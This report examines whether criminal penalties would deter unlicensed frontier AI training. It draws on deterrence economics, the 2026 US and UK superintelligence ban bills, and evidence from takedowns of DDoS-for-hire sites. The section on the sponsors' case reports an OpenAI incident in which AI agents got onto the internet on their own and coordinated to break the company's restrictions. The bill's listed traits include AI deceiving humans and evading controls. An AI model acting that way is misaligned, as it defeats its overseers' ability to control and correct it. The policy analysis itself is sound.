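# Would criminal penalties deter unlicensed frontier AI training?

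## What would be banned and how punishment is supposed to deter

A criminal ban on unlicensed frontier AI training would make it an offence to train the most capable AI systems without government permission. Several lawmakers drafted such bans in 2026, out of fear that a sufficiently capable system could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its makers' control. Whether the threat of prison would stop people from training such systems is a narrower question than whether those dangers justify a ban. Economists and criminologists have studied deterrence for other crimes since the 1960s, and their research offers some evidence on this question.

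### Training runs, thresholds and licences

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Developers train it by running data through it while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model does its task better. A frontier training run uses very large numbers of specialised chips to produce a model at or near the limit of current ability. The usual measure of its size is the total number of arithmetic operations performed (FLOP, for "floating-point operations"). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy ten thousand such chips for about a year.

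The figure of 10^26 comes from US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The order used it as a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. Companies above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the finished model and share the results of safety tests. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25, with duties to notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents. Under both, developers had to tell the authorities about a training run but did not need their approval, so neither amounted to a licence.

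People should be able to know in advance whether they are about to commit a crime. A compute threshold helps with this because a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before starting it. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure too. But Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They regard compute as a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, and they argue that it should generally not determine by itself which precautions a developer must take. Using the same number to define a crime would rely on it much more heavily than using it as a filter does.

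The boundary also moves, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. There is also disagreement about which computation to count. Work done on a model after the main run can improve it as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Under the preamble to the EU's Act, the computation spent on such work counts towards the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because many developers adjust the same model repeatedly. Prosecutors would need a precise rule on this point, even though regulators can work with a vaguer one.

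The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a regime in which the US government would license AI hardware, the creation of frontier systems and their release. Here, "unlicensed run" means an offence at the creation stage, which is training above the legal limit without the required licence. The memorandum concludes that a full regime of this kind would almost certainly need new legislation, but export control already works on the same principle. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that nobody may send abroad, or to certain countries, without its licence, which officials grant case by case. An applicant for a training licence would probably have to disclose the planned size of the run, its security and the tests to follow, since Executive Order 14110 already made companies report roughly the same things.

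### A crime compared with a refusal, a fine or an order

If officials reject an application, they need some sanction against a developer who goes ahead anyway. It could be a civil fine, for which the government would typically have to show only that a violation was more likely than not. The company would usually pay the fine, and nobody would get a criminal record. The sanction could also be an injunction, a civil order in which a judge tells a particular party to stop. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court and may be jailed for it, but someone has to find the training run and bring a case before a judge can issue the order.

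A criminal ban applies to everyone from the start, and a court can imprison the individuals responsible. Investigators can obtain search and arrest warrants, and a government can request extradition. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, commonly including that the defendant acted knowingly. A criminal ban therefore raises the penalty but can make each one harder to impose. Whether this strengthens deterrence depends on how would-be offenders weigh the size of a punishment against its likelihood.

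### The calculating offender

The economist Gary Becker began developing the standard model of that weighing after a parking decision in the 1960s. He was late for an examination at Columbia University and had to choose between paying for a car park and risking a ticket on the street. He weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the car park, and parked on the street. Becker (1992) recalled in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* that, as he walked to the examination, he realised the city had probably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect parked cars.

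Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, turned this into a theory. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. In symbols, the expected value of an offence is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is what the offence brings in, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the satisfaction the person draws from a given income. A rise in p or in f lowers the total, and so, other things equal, the number of offences. Better lawful opportunities lower that number too.

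A prison term can be compared with a fine by expressing both in money. The cost of prison to the offender is lost earnings plus what they would pay to stay free, so the same sentence costs a high earner more. Most people able to run a frontier training project are presumably high earners. Becker nevertheless preferred fines where they work, because a fine only transfers money, while prison uses up resources such as guards and buildings. But a court can't collect more than the offender owns, so a fine may be too small to deter a very profitable offence.

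The theory implies that if offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters, so a government can save on police by catching very few offenders and punishing them very harshly. Becker thought this helped explain the harsh sentences of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Anglo-Saxon countries, where the odds of capture were low. He also gave reasons why this approach may fail. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in f. Judges or juries may also be reluctant to convict when the sentence looks excessive, in which case raising f lowers p.

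A training run takes time and pays only if someone completes it and puts the model to use, so the calculation needs a further term for the chance that the authorities get there first. A simple version, which treats the offender as indifferent to risk, is that the offender goes ahead if

(1 − q)G − pF − C > 0

Here G is the gain from a successful run, q the chance that someone stops the run before it produces that gain, p the chance of punishment, F the penalty in money terms and C the cost of the run, including the cost of hiding it. The zero on the right assumes that the best lawful alternative is worth nothing. If a licence is easy to get, that alternative has some value, and the unlicensed run has to be worth more.

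In an example with invented figures, a developer stands to gain $2 billion at a cost of $500 million, and faces a 5% chance of a penalty equivalent to $2 billion and a 10% chance of interdiction.

| Invented case | Calculation ($ million) | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,800 − 100 − 500 | 1,200 |
| F doubled to $4,000 million | 1,800 − 200 − 500 | 1,100 |
| p doubled to 10% | 1,800 − 200 − 500 | 1,100 |
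| q doubled to 20% | 1,600 − 100 − 500 | 1,000 |
| F raised to $26,000 million | 1,800 − 1,300 − 500 | 0 |
| p raised to 65% | 1,800 − 1,300 − 500 | 0 |
| q raised to 70% | 600 − 100 − 500 | 0 |
| p raised to 30% and q to 50% | 1,000 − 600 − 500 | −100 |

Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, because the rule depends only on their product. To deter this developer through severity alone, lawmakers would have to multiply the penalty by thirteen. Few companies could pay a fine that large, and a prison sentence may never be severe enough, because it can't exceed a lifetime. Smaller increases in p and q together would be enough.

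The size of the expected gain matters even more. Raising q by one percentage point reduces the expected payoff by a hundredth of G, whereas raising p by one point reduces it by a hundredth of F. G and F are equal in the example. If the developer instead expects $20,000 million from the run and nothing else changes, even certain punishment would leave a net gain of $15,500 million. With the chance of punishment back at 5%, the chance of interdiction would have to reach 97% before the run stopped being worthwhile. On this arithmetic, a developer who believes a frontier model is worth a fortune is very hard to deter with a capped penalty.

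### What researchers found about certainty, severity and speed

The preference for likelier punishment over harsher punishment comes from evidence about how people behave, not from the rule itself. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a criminologist's review for economists, reported that studies of police presence consistently find deterrent effects, while studies of lengthening already long sentences find a modest effect at most. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a survey of the economics literature, called the evidence for deterrence mixed. It found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

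The studies behind the verdict on severity are worth a closer look, because they show what kind of severity researchers tested. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a later chapter with the same main title, picks out a handful as convincing:

- Raphael and Ludwig examined Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent gun offenders with felony records to federal court, where sentences were much longer. They compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with cities on similar trends, and found no apparent effect on homicide.
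- Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending in Florida at the age of 18, when punishment becomes markedly more likely and harsher. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.
- Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimate of their risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, with no convincing change in the crimes they reported.
- Helland and Tabarrok did find an effect. Californians with two "strikes", who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one. The cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

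Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed research on incarceration and reran some of the analyses, similarly concluded that the prospect of prison does little to deter crime at current margins.

Penalties can still matter. Nagin also describes a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got people to pay overdue fines. He thinks crime falls noticeably when an offence goes from carrying no sentence to carrying some sentence, and that longer sentences then add little. He sets the first effect aside for practical purposes, because nobody proposes to cut the sentence for serious crime to zero. But most countries now have little or no penalty for unlicensed training. If deterrence follows a similar pattern for this offence, which is an assumption, then making it a crime with a real risk of prison could deter a good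 deal, and raising the sentence from ten years to twenty could add very little.

The evidence on certainty is stronger, but it mostly concerns visible police officers. When terror alerts in Washington, D.C. raised police presence by perhaps half, crime fell. Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at high-crime spots in a randomised experiment, and calls about crime dropped by 6% to 13%. Nagin calls officers in this role sentinels, because their presence stops the offence from starting. He finds much less evidence that quicker responses or better detective work deter crime. He also cites the German arrest of the entire Danish police force in September 1944, after which robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. An unlicensed training run is more like fraud than robbery, because it happens indoors, out of sight of patrols. The findings on certainty therefore apply to AI training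 only if something acts as a sentinel, such as inspectors in data centres.

Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as the product of the probabilities that the authorities catch the offender, that they then prosecute, that a court convicts, and that it imposes a sanction. Nearly all the evidence concerns the probability of being caught. This may be partly because arrest already brings disgrace and the loss of a career, whatever the court decides later. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment deters more. Few studies separate the stages, so this should count as a gap in the research and not as a finding that convictions are irrelevant.

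Speed is the least settled of the three. NSI (2024), a review of how people's perceptions of risk affect whether they break rules, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is more doubtful about speed, because it is hard to measure and its effect is ambiguous even in theory. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison may sensibly want to get it over with.

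It is unclear how much of this applies to AI developers, because most of the research concerns street crime by individuals, and white-collar offences have been studied far less. The NIJ says harsher penalties have a weak deterrent effect partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A company with a legal department would know them exactly, so severity might deter it more than it deters a car thief. None of these reviews tests that, but there is separate research on punishing companies.

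### Deterrence, interdiction, incapacitation and obedience

A law can reduce unlicensed training without frightening anybody, and the ways in which it might do so call for different policies.

Criminal penalties deter when someone who could carry out a training run considers the likely punishment and decides against it. Deterrence therefore depends on what that person believes about the probability of punishment, p, and its severity, F, rather than on their true values. Interdiction prevents the run physically or commercially, as when a supplier withholds the chips or officers shut the data centre in the second month. It works even on people who do not know or care about the law. The probability of interdiction, q, can also deter, since a developer who expects the authorities to stop the run may not bother to begin. But a rise in q stops more runs even if developers are unaware of it, while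 a rise in p has no deterrent effect unless they know about it.

Incapacitation means removing offenders, usually to prison, so that they cannot offend again for a while. It begins only after deterrence has failed. The effect is fairly direct for a burglar, but for a training run it depends on whether the prisoner's colleagues can carry on and who holds the chips. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that, compared with punishments outside prison, prison leaves later offending unchanged or slightly raises it.

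Some people obey a law because it is the law, or because they think the act is wrong. In his Nobel lecture, Becker accepted that many people do not commit crimes even when crime would be profitable and nobody would catch them. These people do not weigh the gain against the punishment, so for them F could be a token sum. If most frontier developers are like this, a ban could achieve nearly full compliance with a mild penalty, and it would be wrong to credit the prison sentence for that compliance.

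### What would count as evidence that a ban deters

If a country bans unlicensed training and no unlicensed run comes to light, the result is equally consistent with successful deterrence, a shortage of chips, developers who would have obeyed anyway, a lack of interest in training above the limit, or runs that nobody noticed. The number of prosecutions is no better as a measure of deterrence, because a threat that works perfectly produces none. For this reason, Nagin rejects arrests per reported crime as a measure of the risk that would-be offenders perceive.

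Early studies of prison had related problems. Those from the 1960s and 1970s compared crime rates and punishments across American states, and could not separate deterrence from incapacitation, or tell whether punishment was affecting crime or crime was affecting punishment. Nagin trusts studies that use a sudden change in the threat of punishment, unrelated to the trend in crime, and compare people who faced the change with a similar group who did not. Similar evidence for a training ban would show that developers with the means and a motive to exceed the limit cancelled, shrank or licensed their plans when the penalty or the risk of detection rose. Their supply of chips would have to stay the same, and comparable developers outside the law's reach would have to carry on. Internal documents that cite the penalty as the reason would help a great deal.

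Anyone measuring deterrence would also need to look for displacement, which is when offenders move to another place or method after enforcement. A developer who moves a training run abroad has responded to the threat, but the model still gets built. A cluster of runs just under the threshold would also be ambiguous, because the developers would technically be obeying the law but might be making up the difference with better algorithms or with work after the main run.

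Evidence of this quality may never exist for AI. Few organisations can attempt a frontier training run, so even a ban that deterred several of them would produce little data to analyse, and a single run that went ahead could matter more than all those that did not. There are better records for other offences, where governments have already used arrests, long sentences and control of supplies against people who stood to profit and had places to hide.

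## The criminal bans drafted in 2026

How well evidence from other crimes applies to AI depends on what lawmakers want to criminalize. The most developed proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the US Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. A British bill with a similar aim appeared the same month, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

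### What the American bill forbids

The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of the term. The first covers any system that outperforms people in most domains or cognitive tasks. The second covers any system that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carry it out. Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had used a lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their plans. It included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so.

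Even under the narrower wording, a court would have to decide which domains count, how to measure "most" of them, and which human to compare the system with. The choice of human matters because a model can outperform the average adult at contract law and still do worse than a specialist.

The bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who examined the text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that it covers any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives others that Casar named, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or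 biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the listed traits, and use inside the developer's own company would count as deployment.

Those verbs cover much more than an unlicensed training run. On the face of it, a company that trained such a model years ago and still keeps it on its servers would possess a banned system. An investor could commit the offence just by paying for one.

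The bill comes closest to banning unlicensed runs in its pause on "advanced" AI, which covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence, to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call.

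During the pause, however, nobody could get a charter. A developer who wanted to stay within the law could train a smaller model or wait. In Becker's model, better lawful options reduce offending, so deterrence would depend more on the threat of punishment during a long pause than under a charter system with quick decisions.

The limit is also fairly low. It is a tenth of the 10^26 in the revoked executive order, and about a thousand A100 chips could reach it in a year at the speed given earlier. The EU uses the same number only to impose duties on developers, whereas crossing it here could bring a prison sentence.

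### Twenty years in prison and a "corporate death penalty"

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years "in some cases", according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In their September summary, the sponsors promised a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The news site MeriTalk explains this as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business.

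The summary applies these penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. Because attempts are covered, the authorities could bring charges in the first weeks of a training run, before there is a finished model to steal or copy. "Circumvent" might cover a company that splits one large run between two subsidiaries to keep each below 10^25.

A company facing dissolution stands to lose everything it is worth, so the penalty grows with the company, unlike the fixed penalty in the earlier invented example. This could be a strong threat to a large developer with other products and many shareholders. It would matter much less to a start-up that exists for a single training run, so almost all of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of prison for its founders. Prosecutors and juries may also hesitate to destroy a large employer, and Becker warned that a harsher punishment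 can make conviction less likely.

The sponsors described the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which is only loosely right. Under section 222 of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who violates the ban on developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon faces 25 years to life in prison. Section 832 of the federal criminal code has a 20-year maximum, but it covers people who take part in or support a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme.

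A nuclear reactor is arguably a better comparison than a bomb for an unlicensed training run, because the government does license reactors. Wilfully possessing or using a reactor without a licence carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country. The AI bill's penalty is therefore milder than the one for bombs and harsher than the ordinary one for an unlicensed reactor.

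The sponsors' comparison leaves out a second difference, the state of mind each law requires. The ban on atomic weapons applies to people who act knowingly, and the reactor offence to people who act wilfully. The AI bill's criminal penalties also reach people who are merely reckless, according to Reason. Longer sentences seem to add little to deterrence, so the required state of mind may matter more than whether the maximum is 20 years or 25, because it affects how many cases a prosecutor can win.

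### What a prosecutor would have to prove

If a company trained a large model during the pause, the prosecutor would have to show that it trained the system, that the training took at least 10^25 operations, and that the accused were at least reckless about that. Investigators can get the number and type of chips from invoices and the running time from logs or electricity records, and an expert can calculate the number of operations from these. Chips rarely run at full speed, so a defendant might well dispute an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25, but could not plausibly argue that a run estimated at 10^27 was under the limit. Few developers could claim that they passed the limit by accident, since they plan the size of a run before paying for it.

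A precursor trait is much harder to prove. The prosecutor would need access to the model and a test for, say, the capacity to automate AI research. The result would depend on the tasks, the wording of the testers' instructions and the software tools the model was allowed to use. The defence could hire its own testers and get a different answer. Jurors would then have to choose between the experts on a question that divides the field.

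A developer can calculate the number of operations in advance but can't be certain what a model can do until it exists. Someone deciding whether to start a training run would therefore have to predict whether the resulting model will be illegal.

The drafters have a decent reason to include recklessness. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the law required knowledge, a developer could say that nobody knew the model would be able to automate research until training had finished. Under a recklessness standard, the prosecutor could point out that the company's previous, smaller model was already close to doing so, and that its managers had read the test results.

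But those test results exist only if the company ran the tests. A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities creates evidence that it knew of the risk, while one that doesn't test can claim ignorance. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which would limit this defence, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. Unless the law protects companies that test and report, it might discourage some of the safety work that its sponsors want.

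### The vagueness objection and the sponsors' case

Writing in Reason, Schlangen mainly objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. He also finds its central terms unclear. In November Casar called for a ban on "RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. The closest trait in the bill, automating or greatly accelerating AI research, may already describe existing systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. He thinks "automate" is less debatable, because the sponsors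 said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He argues that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies are building now.

The objections that the law is too broad and that it is too vague are in tension. If everyone agrees that today's leading models have a listed trait, their developers have fair warning. They can still object that the law covers too much, but that is for Congress to settle. Vagueness is a worry mainly for people with weaker systems. A coding assistant that makes an AI researcher 20% faster accelerates research, for example, but its maker can't tell from the text whether that is enough for a prison sentence.

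American courts strike down criminal laws that fail to give ordinary people fair notice. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that raised sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court said it did not doubt that laws applying a standard like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did were constitutional.

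A prosecutor would argue that testing a real model for a listed trait belongs in that safer group, which seems reasonable. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence looks easier to challenge, because there is no agreed example of a superintelligent system and so no record of which traits lead to one. The phrase would hardly matter if courts treated the six traits as the whole definition, but if they treated them only as examples, a developer could face prison over a trait the law doesn't list.

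The sponsors answer the complaint about harm by arguing, roughly, that a law that waits for harm would come too late. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an incident at OpenAI, revealed in July 2026, in which more than a thousand AI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Casar argued that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

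Some people in the industry agree with them. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

The OpenAI incident supports the bill's unusual ban on development and internal use, because a law that covered only products on sale might never have applied to those agents. The incident gives weaker support to the wording of the precursor test, since a limit on operations also takes effect before any harm and is far easier to follow. Congress could make exceeding the operation limit punishable by prison and leave the traits to the new department, which could test models and order changes without having to convince a jury.

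Casar seems to be heading in the other direction. In a November interview, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress. He thought it might win some Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. If the narrower law kept the same wording and carried prison terms, every conviction would depend on a trait that prosecutors would struggle to prove.

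Other critics object more to how far the ban goes than to its wording. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to accompany their ban, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not those were in place.

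### The British bill and the prospects of both

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced it in September 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start the UK towards leading talks on an international agreement. A British prosecutor would therefore have the same difficulty as an American one in deciding what counts as a precursor.

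Sobel's bill will probably not become law. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual member introduced it, not the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because parliament gives them little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that members often propose them to raise awareness.

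ControlAI wants a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, but the government favours starting with international agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 report in Business Quarter, said he had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. His remarks concerned AI legislation in general, so they suggest how ministers see Sobel's bill but are not a direct reply to it.

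The American bill had not become law by early December 2026 either. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

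### Bills that rely on fines and approvals

Most other proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI without making unlicensed training a crime. Senators including Mitt Romney introduced an early one, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, in December 2024. The bill would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before deployment. It lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

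Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which went to a Senate committee. Congress Docket gives the bill's threshold as more than 10^26 operations. Developers above that limit would have to take part in a government testing programme before deploying a model. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty for deploying without complying at at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme would also prepare options for government control of superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki.

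Three further proposals were before Congress in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a report that month by the news site Transformer, found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much they require before that point.

| Proposal | What it would require | Consequence or further power |
|---|---|---|
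| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence or precursor systems; a pause at 10^25 operations, then a charter | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing before deployment, above 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Government can block dangerous models |
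| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Liability for unintended harm to others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A daily fine is easier to impose than a prison sentence because civil cases have a lower standard of proof, but it may be too small. At the minimum rate, a full year of violation would cost $365 million. The developer in the earlier example expected to gain $2 billion at a cost of $500 million, so even if it were certain to pay that fine, it would come out more than $1.1 billion ahead unless someone stopped it. Courts could set the fine higher, and a judge could order a company to stop if it kept paying, but a company might still treat the minimum fine as a business expense.

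The SAFE AI draft instead tries to make violators more likely to be caught. It would put evaluators inside companies, which is about as close as AI regulation gets to Nagin's sentinels, the police officers whose visible presence stops a crime from starting. But the evaluators could watch only companies the government already knew about, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

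The Hawley–Blumenthal fine and Schiff's approval requirement both apply when a developer deploys or releases a model. This makes enforcement simpler, because a company can hardly sell a model to the public in secret, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. But by then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and a thief may have copied it. A criminal ban on training would apply earlier, when stopping the work would do more good but outsiders could observe much less.

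## Attack-for-hire websites and the police takedowns since 2018

Police in more than twenty countries have worked together to shut down websites that attack other people's computers for a fee. Running such a site or buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but new sites keep opening. Researchers have counted the attacks before and after several of the police operations, so there is more direct evidence of what enforcement changed than there is for most other crimes.

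### What the websites sell, and to whom

Attack-for-hire websites, known as booters or stressers, sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a computer with so much traffic that it can't respond to anyone else. The customer enters the victim's internet address, picks a type and length of attack, and pays. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of unlimited use at around $20 a month. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. It can cut off a home connection or an unprotected server but is often too weak to take down a major site.

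Many of these attacks work by reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured servers around the world and forges the return address, so the requests seem to come from the victim. The servers then send their much larger replies to the victim. The booter doesn't own those servers, and they stay online when police seize its website.

For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment from four attack-for-hire websites. The cheap packages, at $8 to $20, delivered an average of 1.4 gigabits per second, enough to take down an ordinary website. A premium package for $179 peaked at about 20 gigabits per second, roughly a quarter of what the seller promised.

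Many customers are video gamers who want to knock an opponent offline, and some are teenagers disrupting online exams at school. Operators often present booters as tools for testing one's own server. Investigators found this to be a pretence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, which cites thousands of messages between operators and customers. Many customers still wrongly believe that using a booter is legal. Police have mostly pursued the operators because they think most customers are minors.

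Many operators of attack-for-hire sites started out as customers. Most earn very little, though a few large sites have made thousands of dollars a month, and one, vDOS, reportedly took in more than $600,000 over two years. Operators interviewed by researchers in 2014 were not worried about the police.

### How researchers count the attacks

Researchers track reflection attacks with honeypots, which are computers set up to look like the badly configured servers these attacks use. When a booter tries to use a honeypot, the honeypot records the victim's address and the time but doesn't pass the attack on. Booters also publish running totals of their attacks to attract customers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, checked these totals for signs of fabrication and found few. The totals also dropped at the same times as the honeypot counts.

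Neither source is complete. Honeypots miss attacks that don't use reflection, and they record some that didn't come from booters. They also show the victim's location but not the attacker's. Still, researchers can compare several counts of the same market, week by week, over years, whereas for most crimes they have to rely on what victims report to the police.

### Two verdicts on the seizure of December 2018

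On 19 December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains (the web addresses customers use), and prosecutors charged three people. The operation came just before Christmas because attacks tend to rise when children are at home playing games. Two teams studied the takedown and reached different conclusions.

Kopp and colleagues used traffic records from two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, to compare the 30 and 40 days before the seizure with the same periods after it. Requests to the servers that reflect attacks fell steeply. For one type of server, the daily average at the exchange dropped to 22.5% of its earlier level over the 30-day period. But neither the attack traffic that reached victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. One seized booter was back within three days, on a domain registered six months earlier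 and left unused, and its customers could still log in with their old passwords.

Collier and colleagues estimated from honeypot records that attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. Attacks began to increase again in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

The results probably differ because the teams measured attacks differently. Collier and colleagues compared attacks with a prediction based on the long-term trend and the season. Kopp and colleagues compared raw levels over about four months, so if attacks would otherwise have risen over the holidays, a flat line could hide a real reduction. Their most careful count also covered only large attacks that exploited NTP, the system computers use to set their clocks, while Collier and colleagues found that the drop came mostly from attacks through another system, LDAP. Both results could therefore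 be right if customers launched fewer attacks overall for a while but large NTP attacks continued.

### Seizures, sentences and a closed forum

*Booting the Booters* mainly compares different kinds of enforcement. Collier and colleagues modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, found five periods when it fell well below the prediction, and matched these with events in the news.

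| Event | Attacks compared with prediction | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

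The longest drop in attacks came after a private company, HackForums, removed its section for booters and banned their adverts. HackForums was a large English-language hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. Its owner made the change after a phone call with an FBI agent. The booters could keep operating, but new customers had more trouble finding one that worked.

PayPal, another private company, had similar leverage over payments. When it shut down accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS lost revenue without anyone going to court, though it probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

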